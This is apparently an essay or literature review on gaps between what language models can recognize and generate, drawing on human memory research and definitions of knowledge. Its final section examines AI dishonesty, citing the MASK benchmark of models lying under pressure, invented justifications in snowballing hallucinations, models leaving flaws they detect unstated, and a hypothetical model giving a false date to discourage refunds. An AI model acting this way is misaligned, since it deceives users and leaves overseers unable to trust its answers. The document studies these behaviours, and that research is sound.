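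At the end of the list, the probes could still identify the position of the winning option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, the reverse was true. Wong and colleagues conclude that a model first selects an option by its content and then finds the matching letter, and they report causal tests that support this order.

Generation-only results could therefore arise at the second step, when a model has selected the right option but writes the wrong letter.

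The researchers could also use the hidden state at the end of an option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The state at the end of the first option cannot depend on the other options, because the model has not processed them yet. When choosing from a list, the model may therefore first judge each option separately, much as it would for a yes/no question, and then compare them.

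### Whether different forms share a mechanism

No known study traces the same fact through an open question and a multiple-choice question inside one model. The closest comparison is in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), where five models judged the same texts with both a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as "Yes" or "No". Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked if they were similar.

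The two forms shared components in the middle and later layers, while other components turned the judgment into a rating or a label. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the inconsistency mainly to this conversion. A similar weakness might explain part of the probe's advantage in *Inside-Out*, where the validator had to answer with the letter A or B.

The shared components may not be the ones that verify facts, though. Switching them off in Qwen2.5-7B raised its accuracy on a set of true and false claims from 81.5% to 84.0%, while switching off an equal number of random components reduced it to 48.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the shared components reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 47.5%, about as low as with random components. Judging a text and verifying a claim thus seem largely separate in Qwen, but the Llama result does not show this separation.

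These models read from left to right, so if an open prompt and a multiple-choice prompt begin with the same question, their hidden states are identical until the options begin. Any difference in the result must arise after that point. Researchers could compare recall and recognition directly by copying hidden states from the multiple-choice run into the open run. This could show which states enable the model to produce the answer, and whether only states from the correct option do so.

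## Whether a gap shows stored knowledge that cannot be retrieved

The claim that models store facts they cannot retrieve often rests on cases where a model recognizes an answer but cannot generate it. For example, a model may pick Oasis from a list when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, but fail to name the band without the list. The argument is that picking Oasis shows the model has stored the fact, so its failure to produce the name must be a failure of retrieval.

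The model may have picked Oasis by elimination. A name that it fails to produce under greedy decoding may also still appear in random samples or in answer to a different question. Even if the model did learn the link between the band and the club, it may be too weak to produce the name, rather than intact but inaccessible.

The psychologists Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished the information a person has in memory (available) from the part the person can reach with a given cue (accessible). They called comparisons of recognition and recall "only partly relevant" to this distinction. In a recognition test, people see the whole word and only have to decide whether they studied it, which may take less information than reproducing it. Recognizing a word therefore doesn't show that a person has enough information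 to produce it. Calderon and colleagues avoid this problem in language models by counting a fact as encoded only if the model can produce the answer in some context.

### Changing the cue instead of the test

Tulving and Pearlstone changed the cue while keeping the task the same. They played lists of words to 929 high-school students, naming a category before the words that belonged to it, such as "weapons" before "bomb". Half of each class then tried to recall the words with the category names in front of them, and the other half without. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given the category names recalled 19.8 more words, or 126% more, which implies about 36 words with the names and 16 without.

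Both halves had learned the words under the same conditions, so the difference must have arisen at recall. Guessing explains little of it. According to published norms, a category name would bring a given listed word to mind only 5% to 8% of the time on average, so guessing at all 48 would yield at most about four. When the students who had started without the category names tried again with them, they recalled significantly more words on eight of the nine lists.

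A category name may remind a student of a word, but it also narrows the search to a few words. The Wikipedia passages that Calderon and colleagues use could likewise both help a model retrieve a fact and narrow the possible answers. Only the first effect would show that the model had a strong association it could not otherwise retrieve.

### Three accounts of human memory

In the simplest account, each item in memory has a single strength, and recall requires more strength than recognition. *When is recall higher than recognition?* (Tulving, 1968) describes related explanations from that time, in which recognition is easier because there are fewer alternatives and because identifying a word takes less information than reproducing it. If the two tests differ only in how much strength they require, people should recognize every word they can recall.

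Tulving found that people can fail to recognize words they are able to recall. Sixteen students studied 48 pairs of words, such as "tooth-ache" and "air-port", until they could give the second word of every pair in two consecutive rounds. They then had unlimited time to pick out the 48 second words from a list of 96 words. On average they found 43.4 and missed 4.6, although they had just recalled them all. In the recall test they had seen "tooth", but in the recognition test they saw "ache" without it. Tulving considered it safe to assume that recognition would have been at least as good as recall if "tooth" had appeared beside "ache".

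The second account, generation-recognition theory, divides recall into two stages. A person brings candidates to mind and then checks each one, as in a recognition test. Walter Kintsch proposed an influential version in 1970. According to *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (Muter, 1978), this account also implies that people recognize everything they can recall, because any word they recall has already passed the check. John Anderson and Gordon Bower, among others, later allowed for exceptions. In their version, a word with several meanings has several entries in memory, and a recognition test may lead to a different entry from the one the person used in recall.

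Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson gave a third account, encoding specificity, in 1973. In their account, a cue works to the extent that it matches how the person stored the item, so even a word's strongest associates may not help. The word shown in a recognition test is also a cue, and it can fail for the same reason. In a typical experiment, people study the pair "glue–chair", look for "chair" in a recognition test, and then try to recall it when given "glue". They often recall words that they have just failed to recognize.

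Tulving and Wiseman summarized 40 conditions from 12 such experiments in 1975 and fitted a formula to them:

P(recognized | recalled) = P(recognized) + 0.5 × [P(recognized) − P(recognized)²]

If people recognize half of all the words, the formula predicts that they recognize 62.5% of the words they recall. That figure would be 100% if recall guaranteed recognition and 50% if the two were unrelated, so the link is surprisingly weak.

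These experiments test memory for a list, but Muter found the same failure with general knowledge. He gave 54 students a page of 32 surnames and asked them to circle those of people who were famous before 1950. The students later tried to recall the 16 famous surnames from first names and short descriptions. They had not circled 53.4% of the names they recalled.

Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, tested whether ambiguity causes people to miss names in a recognition test that they can later recall. Half of the famous surnames were common, like Cooper, and half were rare, like Kierkegaard. The 24 students recognized 45.8% of the common names and 47.4% of the rare ones. But among the names they recalled, they had failed to recognize about 35% of the common ones and only 1.4% (two cases) of the rare ones. Someone who reads "Cooper" alone may think of a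 neighbor, while a question that includes "James Fenimore" and *The Last of the Mohicans* makes it clear which Cooper is meant.

Muter took this as support for generation-recognition theory, which predicts that a name with only one entry in memory should not show such failures. He argued that encoding specificity gives no reason for rare names to differ from common ones. Tulving and Olga Watkins had earlier found the usual failures with words that have one dictionary meaning, such as "cactus". Muter replied that such a word could still have several entries in memory, since people know more than one kind of cactus.

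### What the accounts predict for models

Applied to language models, the three accounts lead to different predictions:

| Account | Generation-only facts | Can a change help recall but harm recognition? | What should recover a missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strength, two thresholds | None, apart from chance | No | Repeated sampling, if the answer is close to the threshold |
| Generating, then checking | None, unless a name is ambiguous | Yes | Listing more candidates and checking them |
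| Matching cues | Possible if the validator query is a worse cue | Yes | A context closer to the training text |

The threshold account fits well with the training experiments by Davidson and colleagues, who infer that validating a fact and generating it require different amounts of exposure. It also fits their finding that models still accept an outdated answer after learning to generate a new one. The old answer could be strong enough to meet the lower threshold for validation but too weak for the model to generate it instead of the new one. But they did not test whether a different context would make the models generate the answers they could only validate, so a mismatch between the question and the training text could also have contributed to the gap.

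Generation-only facts, such as the trivia answers that GPT-4 gave and then failed to accept, seem to be evidence against the view that each fact has a single strength in memory and for the view that retrieval depends on matching cues. But the comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Tulving's students failed to recognize "ache" because the test left out "tooth", while a validator query usually repeats the question and adds the answer. By Tulving's reasoning, the model should therefore do at least as well on the validator query as on the open question. Ambiguity is also an unlikely cause, because the repeated question identifies the intended Cooper. Either the validator query's wording makes it a worse cue, or the error arises later, when the model turns its judgment into "Yes", "No" or a letter.

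A model that answers immediately writes the name without a separate check, so generating and then checking is a poor description of what it does. The description fits thinking better, because the model can then write down several candidates and compare them. Calderon and colleagues liken the benefit of thinking to the way people resolve a tip-of-the-tongue state, by deliberately recalling related things until the word comes. They also compare success on multiple-choice questions to the feeling of knowing, in which people expect to recognize an answer they cannot recall. They present these as parallels in function and do not claim that models work like human memory. Recalling related things could help by supplying candidates or a better cue, so the benefit of thinking fits both accounts.

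### The word-frequency effect

Another result in people is hard to explain if a single memory strength determines both recall and recognition. People can write down more words from memory after studying a list of common words than after studying a list of rare ones, as Criss, Aue and Smith (2011) describe. But they do better with rare words in recognition tests, which Popov and Reder call one of the most robust findings about recognition memory.

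*Déjà vu experiences in healthy subjects are unrelated to laboratory tests* gives typical figures for recognition:

| | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Studied words accepted | 87.9% | 75.7% |
| New words rejected | 79.2% | 69.0% |

If studying gave either common or rare words more strength, people should both recall and recognize that kind of word better. Moving the two thresholds cannot give common words the advantage on one test and rare words the advantage on the other. A greater readiness to say yes to rare words cannot explain the table either, because it would also make people accept more rare words they had not studied.

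The evidence on recall is less consistent. MacLeod and Kampe (1996), in *Word Frequency Effects on Recall, Recognition, and Word Fragment Completion Tests*, found no effect of word frequency on free recall in one experiment, and results vary when common and rare words appear in the same list. Even equal recall is hard to explain if a single memory strength determines both recognition and recall, because a difference large enough to affect recognition should normally affect recall too.

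*The item/order account of word frequency effects* describes one explanation, that free recall and recognition depend on different information. Common words are easy to process, which leaves people able to remember their order and helps free recall, while rare words draw attention to themselves, which helps recognition. *Bilingual Proficiency Effects on Word Recall and Recognition* similarly reports that people recall words more easily in their first language but recognize them more easily in a second.

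### Whether reversed questions show the same thing

Reverse questions seem to show the same kind of crossover. Compared with forward questions, most models do worse on reverse questions when they are open but better when they are multiple-choice. This could not happen if each fact had a single strength and the multiple-choice questions were equally hard in both directions.

In the word experiments, however, people judged each word separately, while success on a multiple-choice question depends on the distractors. Suppose that a direct question and its reverse each have five plausible wrong answers. Each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of outranking the right one on the direct question and a 15% chance on the reverse question, because the association is weaker in reverse. The multiple-choice version of the direct question includes three of its five plausible wrong answers. The reverse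 version includes only one, along with two options that the question itself rules out.

| | Direct | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 0.85⁵ = 44% |
| Multiple choice | 0.9³ = 73% | 0.85 = 85% |

The weaker association gives the better multiple-choice score, so the crossover does not rule out a single strength.

An experimenter could make the distractors comparable by using four bands and their four bassists. Each direct question would name a band and list all four bassists, and each reverse question would name a bassist and list all four bands. Both sets would use the same 12 wrong pairings of band and bassist. If models still did worse in reverse on open questions but not on multiple-choice ones, it would be hard to defend the idea that each fact has a single strength. Even then, the models might have learned the association in only one direction.

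The open questions alone provide somewhat better evidence. If each fact had one strength and reverse questions simply required more of it, a model that passed the reverse questions about a fact should also pass the direct ones. GPT-5 does not fully fit this pattern. It passes both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it has encoded but all four questions for only about 65%, so for roughly 9% it passes the reverse questions but fails at least one direct question. Some of these facts may be near the pass mark, with the results differing by chance. The competing answers also differ, because they are people in one direction and bands in the other. The same association could therefore be strong enough to produce the right answer in one direction but not the other, without any failure of access.

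### Different definitions of knowing the same fact

Whether a model knows a fact that it can recognize but not generate also depends on the definition of knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares definitions from philosophy with those that researchers apply to language models. Many studies follow LAMA, a 2019 test in which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence that states it. Fierro and colleagues point out that one successful wording is enough, even if the model fails with others.

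They say that a model believes a claim if it is much more confident in it than in the alternatives. In their version of one philosophical view, a model knows a claim if the claim is true and the model believes it, believes whatever follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but denied that mammals lay eggs. By this definition, it did not know that platypuses are mammals, and many people would fail in the same way. By a looser definition, which requires only that the relevant consequences are probably right, the model did know it.

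To see how much the choice matters, take the invented fact that Edith Marlowe designed the Carrow lighthouse, and suppose a model behaves as follows:

- It completes "The architect of the Carrow lighthouse was" with "Edith Marlowe".
- When continuing an encyclopedia passage about the lighthouse, it gives her name on seven of eight tries.
- Asked who designed the lighthouse, it usually says "Thomas Hale". Marlowe is its second most probable answer, ahead of nine other wrong names.
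- Asked which lighthouse Marlowe designed, it never names Carrow.
- Asked about each candidate separately, it says "Yes" to Marlowe and "No" to Hale and the other nine.
- Asked whether Marlowe ever designed a lighthouse, it says "No".

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| One correct completion (LAMA) | Known |
| Passing at least one passage task (Calderon and colleagues) | Encoded |
| Passing all four open questions (Calderon and colleagues) | Not known |
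| Share of wrong answers ranked below the right one, by answer probability (Gekhman and colleagues) | K = 0.9 |
| The same share, by the validator's score | K = 1 |
| True belief without contradictions (Fierro and colleagues) | Not known |

The model's behavior is the same in every row. Even what the model believes is uncertain, because it is more confident in Hale after the open question but more confident in Marlowe when it judges the two names separately. Fierro and colleagues used yes/no questions for their platypus example, and by that method the model believes that Marlowe was the architect.

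Other definitions depend on how the model reached its answer. One requires a justification, and another requires that the belief come from "intellectual virtue", which roughly means aiming at the truth and succeeding for that reason. In a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, these were the most widely accepted definitions. Among philosophers, 62% accepted the virtue definition, as did 57% of computer scientists. By that definition, a model that chooses Oasis only by eliminating other bands arguably doesn't know the fact, because it would have chosen any Manchester band in its place. Whether an answer is right doesn't show how the model chose it, but Fierro and colleagues suggest that studying model internals might help separate recall from guessing.

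The survey also asked whether language models currently know anything. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no, while computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% saying no. A claim that a model "knows" more than it can produce will therefore mean different things to different readers. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether a better cue would make the model produce the answer.

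### Separating weak storage from failed access

If a fact is weakly stored, the right answer should do poorly with every cue that does not give it away. If the fact is stored but the model cannot always retrieve it, the answer should do well with some of these cues and badly with others. A rise in the answer's probability is not enough to distinguish the two cases, because a cue can raise it just by ruling out other answers.

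In the Boardwalk example, the model gave the Smiths a probability of 0.30, Oasis (the right answer) 0.12 and the Stone Roses 0.05. Suppose the examiner adds that the band came from Manchester. If this hint only removes every other answer, the probabilities become 0.64, 0.26 and 0.11. Oasis has more than doubled, but the Smiths are still 2.5 times as likely. If Oasis instead overtakes the Smiths, the hint has changed how strongly the question leads to each band. The useful measure is therefore the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and the most probable wrong one.

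The hint must fit both bands equally well. A date after the Smiths broke up, for instance, would rule them out without helping the model remember anything about Oasis. The examiner should also try similar hints on facts that the model cannot have learned, and subtract any improvement on those facts. This would correct for guessing, as Tulving and Pearlstone's estimate of how many words students could guess from category names did.

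Repeated sampling is less informative. If Oasis has a 3% chance on each try, it has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, but a famous Manchester band might come up that often for any club in the city. If Oasis comes up more often for the Boardwalk than for clubs where it did not start out, the model has some association between the two. The easily recovered answers after pruning suggest the same for many of those failures. If Oasis never appears, the association may be missing, very weak or not retrievable with that question.

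Invented facts allow the most direct test, because the experimenter controls how often each one appears in the training data. If a fact is weakly stored, more repetitions should improve the model's answers to every form of question about it. If the fact is stored but the model cannot retrieve it, more repetitions should improve completions of the training sentence but leave accuracy on other forms of question near zero. Training the model to answer those other forms of question about unrelated facts should then help, although it cannot teach the model the fact being tested.

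Experiments have found both patterns. Davidson and colleagues found that more training closed the gap in most of the models they studied, as expected if the facts were weakly stored. Jang, Kim and Lee found the other pattern when they taught a small model invented capitals. Practice on other countries helped, but more training on the capitals themselves did not. This is strong evidence that the model had stored the facts but could not retrieve them, though it covers only one small model and facts learned from a single kind of sentence.

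Researchers outside the companies that train frontier models can't control the models' exposure to facts in pretraining, so they have to get evidence by changing the cue. Calderon and colleagues do this in their passage tasks, but they score whether an answer is right, not how it ranks against the model's most likely wrong answer. An examiner could run the ratio test on any model that provides probabilities for both the correct name and the wrong one. The examiner would compare the two probabilities after the bare question, after a hint that fits both names, and after the original passage.

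## Whether asserting what one's own validator rejects is dishonest

Suppose a user asks a language model when Giovanni Cassini discovered Saturn's moon Iapetus, and it answers "1672". In a new conversation, the user asks whether Cassini discovered Iapetus in 1672, and the same model answers "No". The right year is 1671, so the model correctly rejected its own earlier answer.

If a museum guide told visitors "1672" when asked about Iapetus and later told a colleague that 1672 was wrong, the colleague might conclude that the guide had misspoken, guessed or lied. The two statements alone don't show which. If a language model did the same, it would also be unclear whether it believes anything about Iapetus at all.

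### False, inconsistent, dishonest and lying

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, so a false statement shows that the system either has a false belief or has stated something it does not believe. The answer "1672" leaves both possibilities open. The validator's "No" seems to rule out the false belief, since a model that believed the answer was 1672 should have said "Yes".

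| Charge | What the answer "1672" conflicts with | Does the example establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| False | The year of the discovery | Yes |
| Inconsistent | The model's own verdict | Yes |
| Dishonest | What the model believed when it answered | Only if the verdict shows that belief |
| A lie | The same belief, with an aim to deceive | No |

Honesty in this sense doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. If the model had answered "1671" while believing that year was wrong, its answer would have been true but dishonest.

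Under the standard philosophical definition given in *Lying and Deception*, you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. This is stricter than the test for dishonesty. Someone who thinks 1671 and 1672 are equally likely believes neither, so stating either as fact would be dishonest but not a lie. Some philosophers argue that a lie needs no intent to deceive. A witness who denies what the whole court has just watched on video may not expect to fool anyone, but many people would still say he lied.

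Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement selected strategically for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. A sales chatbot could therefore lie without having beliefs or intending to deceive anyone. Saying that Iapetus was discovered in 1672 benefits nobody, so it is not a lie under this definition. It is not a lie under the standard definition either, but whether it is dishonest remains open.

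### The argument for dishonesty

The argument that the model was dishonest has two premises: its verdict shows what it believes, and its answer to the user was an assertion. If both are true, the model asserted something it did not believe.

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) measure honesty partly by how often a model's verdict matches its own answer. They study models trained to forget particular knowledge, and they divide honesty into knowing what one knows and expressing it faithfully. They limit the charge of dishonesty to factual or high-risk questions, because varied answers to a creative request can be harmless.

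It may be fair to hold the answer to a standard set by a different prompt, because a user deals with the whole model and has no reason to care which prompt would have brought out the truth. Evans and colleagues give a useful comparison, though they apply it to networks of AI systems. A spokesperson tells the public something she believes, while other staff at her company know it to be false. One might say that the company lied even though she did not.

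There is also a practical reason to look for flaws that a model can detect but does not mention. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary contained flaws, and to describe a flaw in words. They compared these abilities on one scale:

- For generation, they scored an ordinary summary from the model.
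- For discrimination, the model wrote two summaries, and they scored the one that it judged less likely to be flawed.
- For critiquing, the model also wrote two summaries and a criticism of each. People judged how serious and valid the criticisms were, and the researchers scored the summary that came out better.

A perfect chooser between two summaries would win 75% of comparisons against an ordinary summary, if there were no ties. Discrimination and critiquing both improved on ordinary summaries, but discrimination did so by more. As models improved, this gap between detecting a flaw and describing it stayed about the same. The gap also appeared in a logic task, but critiquing did better than discrimination on an addition task and a reading test.

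Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not put into words. They worry about this for tasks that people can't judge without a model's criticisms. If the model can't explain a flaw, the people rating its work will miss it, and training will reward answers that only look good. They call this part of their argument highly speculative.

But their results are weak evidence of dishonesty. They required the model to write a criticism of every summary, so it had no chance to keep silent about a flaw. The model may have sensed a flaw without being able to explain it, as people can with a false smile in a photograph. The discriminator may not have noticed a specific flaw at all, since the researchers suggest that it could recognize the style of a writer whose summaries tended to be poor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The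 Definition of Lying and Deception*, nobody can lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement. Failing to mention a flaw can mislead people, but it is a different fault from asserting "1672".

### Whether the verdict shows a belief

When a model rejects its own answer, the verdict may be the mistake. GPT-4 failed to accept some of its own correct answers to trivia questions, and in those cases the first answer may be the better guide to what the model believes. Showing that the verdict is false does not establish which response reflects the model's belief, because beliefs can be false too. The examiner needs some reason to treat one response as better evidence of belief than the other.

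*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The conditions are meant for internal representations, but they can be applied loosely to verdicts. The "No" looks more like a belief if the model's verdicts are usually right, if it also says "Yes" to 1671, and if the same way of asking works on other subjects. The use condition is harder to meet, because if the model had used its rejection of 1672 when answering, it would presumably have given another year. The contradiction that suggests dishonesty is therefore also evidence that the model did not use the verdict in answering.

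Applied strictly, this objection would also imply that liars lack the beliefs they contradict, which nobody accepts. But a liar uses the belief elsewhere, for example to avoid being caught. Evans and colleagues similarly expect beliefs to predict what a system does where it acts competently, and to correspond to the computations behind its behavior. So if the model uses 1671 when it calculates how many years ago the discovery took place, there is good reason to treat 1671 as its belief. If it uses 1672 there and rejects that year only when asked the yes/no question, the case for believing 1671 is its belief is much weaker.

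The model may also have no settled belief behind either response. Rodriguez and colleagues' 2026 theory treats the validator's probability as the belief of an idealized agent, but they say that real language models have no internally consistent belief of this kind. If so, their rule that an agent never says what it believes is incorrect describes what a consistent model would do, and breaking it does not by itself show dishonesty.

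### Whether the model could have known, and whether it asserted anything

Even if the validator's verdict shows a belief, the model may not have held that belief when it answered. Seeing "1672" next to "Iapetus" can cue an association that the open question did not. A guide who says "1672", hears himself and thinks "no, 1671" has made a mistake and then noticed it. He becomes dishonest only if he keeps telling visitors 1672. This objection is therefore a better excuse for the model's first answer than for a later repetition. Once the model has written the year, the year is part of its context, and the model could question it before building an explanation on it.

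Another defense is that the model was continuing text and did not assert anything. Novelists write false sentences without lying, and a model can produce a sentence because it fits the surrounding text. Gu and colleagues found that some models trained to forget often chose "I don't know" when it was always in the same position on a multiple-choice list. The rate dropped towards chance when the researchers shuffled the options, so the apparent admission of ignorance mostly reflected the option's position.

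This defense is weaker when an assistant answers a direct question. The user asked for a year, and both the wording and the setting present "1672" as the answer. The defense is stronger when the user supplies the falsehood. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automatic detector of dishonest behavior, describes a model continuing a user's draft that says George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. The detector counted the continuation as an assertion, while the reference judge found no commitment to the claim. Such disagreements accounted for 11 of the detector's 13 false alarms on drafts of this kind.

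Finally, the false year serves no purpose, which is a good reason not to call it a lie. But honesty, as Evans and colleagues define it, depends only on whether the model believes what it states. The lack of motive can still be indirect evidence of what the model believes, since it makes a mistake more likely than a concealed belief.

### Models that reject their own explanations

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested how often models make claims that they reject when asked separately. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

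- whether a number is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
- whether a series of listed flights connected two cities (it never did)

The models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4's justifications included the false claims that 10733 equals 3 × 3577, and so is not prime, and that John P. Hale, a New Hampshire senator, had attended the University of Pennsylvania.

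The researchers then took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-4 said that 10733 is not divisible by 3 and that Hale had attended Bowdoin. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognized 87%. A bias towards "No" could have raised these figures, but GPT-4 also named the right college for Hale, which such a bias alone would not explain.

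Zhang and colleagues attribute the false claims to the order in which the model writes. It writes "Yes" or "No" first, in a single step, although working out whether a large number is prime takes many. That word stays in the context, and the model then writes an explanation that fits it, which the researchers call snowballing. On this account, the model writes "3 × 3577" because it has already written "No", whether or not it would accept 3 as a factor in another session.

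The models made fewer errors when asked to think step by step before answering, which supports this explanation. Errors on the senator questions disappeared, and error rates fell to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. In about 95% of the remaining errors, though, GPT-4 made claims it could separately reject. Sampling tokens instead of always taking the most probable one did not help.

These false explanations mislead users, who will take them as the reasons for the answer. A model that gives them is more like a person inventing reasons for a snap judgement than one concealing what he knows. Only the senator questions test recall of facts, and both models are from 2023. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) claims that hallucinations snowball faster in bigger models, so the problem may not disappear as models grow.

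### Errors on facts that a model knows

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) compared a model's answers to the same question in two settings. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two sets of trivia questions. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it answered correctly in one greedy attempt and all five random samples, and as ignorant of it if all six answers were wrong. They set aside facts with a mix of right and wrong answers.

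They then put different text before the questions whose answers the models knew. One version asked for factual and precise answers. Another asked for help in the voice of an invented character. A third described a struggling student, Bob, who only needs to pass a test. The last contained three wrong answers to other questions, such as naming helium as the element with the symbol H. The table gives the range across the three models and two sets of questions. The last column shows how many of the errors disappeared when the researchers also asked for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text".

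| Text before the question | Known facts answered wrongly | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Request for factual answers | 4–12% | 17–34% |
| Invented character | 4–13% | 21–35% |
| Bob's test | 4–14% | 17–28% |
| Wrong answers to other questions | 11–24% | 9–51% |

The same request corrected only 0.8–3.2% of errors on facts the models did not know. Simhi and colleagues conclude that prompting can help when a model gets a fact wrong despite knowing it, but that a model that doesn't know the fact needs to consult an outside source or refuse to answer.

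The first row makes it hard to interpret the errors as dishonesty. Mistral could identify the Java Trench as being in the Indian Ocean but put it in the Pacific when asked for factual answers. Nothing in that prompt rewards a false answer. The answers seem sensitive to any change in the surrounding text, which may also explain some of the repairs. A neutral sentence might also have restored answers that the model gave six times out of six without the altered prompt. The experiment would need such a control to show that the request for care made the difference.

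These errors also differ from the Iapetus example because the researchers established what the model knew by asking it to produce the answer. The errors show that a model's answer can differ from the one it otherwise gives reliably, with no validator involved.

### Measuring belief before applying pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models for motivated falsehoods. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. To measure belief, the benchmark asks the model about a claim three times in neutral terms. For yes/no claims, it also asks two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict or show no knowledge, the benchmark treats the model as having no belief about the claim and does not count it as lying.

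The researchers then put the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement for a client. People wrote these prompts, and the researchers avoided obvious fiction and claims of new evidence, which might change the model's belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of situation, including inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods, and repeating a falsehood the model has already told. A second model identifies the position each response takes, and a program compares that position with the model's belief. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

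Among the ten models in the paper's main table, the share of the 1,500 examples in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but tended to score lower on honesty. Part of that trend could come from the scoring, because an example without a consistent belief never counts as a lie, and smaller models more often lack consistent beliefs.

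The benchmark also includes a version of the validator query. After GPT-4o had responded under pressure, the researchers took it out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement was true. Excluding evasive responses, its reply agreed with the benchmark's label in 83.6% of cases. Here the model rejects its own statement once the pressure is gone, and has usually given the same contrary answer several times before, which is much better evidence of dishonesty than a single "No".

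If an examiner instead treated both Iapetus questions as neutral tests of belief, the model would have no consistent belief, because it answers 1672 to one question and rejects that date in the other. Under the rules, it then could not have lied. A gap that appears without pressure therefore tends to undermine the measurement of belief needed to show that a model lied.

MASK does not check intent separately because its scenarios already include a motive to lie, so some of the answers it counts as lies may be ordinary mistakes. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, a request from an invented character caused errors on 4–13% of the facts a model knew, even though the model had no reason to deceive. Those models were smaller, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it shows why a pressure prompt should be compared with a prompt of similar length and style in which telling the truth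 would work equally well.

Later MASK results vary widely between models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports normalized honesty scores of about 45% for Meta's Code World Model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public part of the benchmark on 12 models and reports high scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It also had the models play a social game in which an impostor must deceive the others, and found no statistically significant relation between honesty on MASK and success as the impostor. With only 12 models, a real relation could easily go undetected.

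In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), changing Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity while it wrote raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for facts the model already knew or the prompt supplied. Since this steering adds no facts about the world, the truth must often have been available to the model when it gave false answers.

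### Four tests for three kinds of gap

Three versions of the Iapetus example show how an examiner might tell a mistake from dishonesty. In the first, the model writes "1672" by a slip, although it normally gives 1671. In the second, the user demands a year and won't accept "I don't know". The model assigns a probability of 30% to 1672, 25% to 1671, and the rest to other years, so it guesses 1672. In the third, a museum has sold tickets for a 350th anniversary in 2022 and has instructed the model to discourage refunds. When a visitor asks about the date, the model says 1672.

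| Test | Slip | Forced guess | Motivated falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rejection stable? | Yes, and the model accepts 1671 | The model rejects 1672 but also 1671 | Yes, and it accepts 1671 when the museum has no part in the conversation |
| Was it available before the answer? | Usually | Only the doubt was | Yes |
| Does the gap follow incentives? | No | It shrinks when "I don't know" is acceptable | Yes, and the false year suits the museum |
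| Does a request for care remove it? | Often | It should turn the answer into a hedge | Sometimes |

The stability test should include other years as well as repeated questions about 1672. Like the agent in the treaty example, a model forced to guess can reject its own answer without being inconsistent. The rejection then shows doubt about 1672, not a belief in 1671. Saying "probably around 1672" would express that doubt, while a bare "1672" would mislead a user who didn't know the model had to guess.

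To test what information the model had available beforehand, the examiner can first ask for the year in a neutral conversation, as MASK does, or let the model think before it answers. Neither method proves that the model used the same information in the original conversation. Steering and other interventions on the model's internal activity come closer to proving this.

The incentive test gives the clearest evidence of a motivated falsehood. Suppose the model gives a wrong year in 10% of neutral conversations, about as often too early as too late. If the museum's instructions raise the error rate to 45%, and nearly all the additional errors are 1672, the motive probably explains them. The examiner can then change the instructions so that 1670 would save the museum money. Slips should stay near 10% whichever year the instructions favor, while motivated falsehoods should shift to 1670. Evans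 and colleagues describe a similar standard for AI lies, in which the statement varies with what benefits the speaker and hardly at all with the facts.

Asking the model to be careful is the weakest of the four. It fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, which look like slips. But telling the model to be honest also raised MASK honesty scores, by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points for the 13B version. An improvement is therefore compatible with either a slip or dishonesty, and a failure to improve could mean a strong motive or an ineffective instruction.

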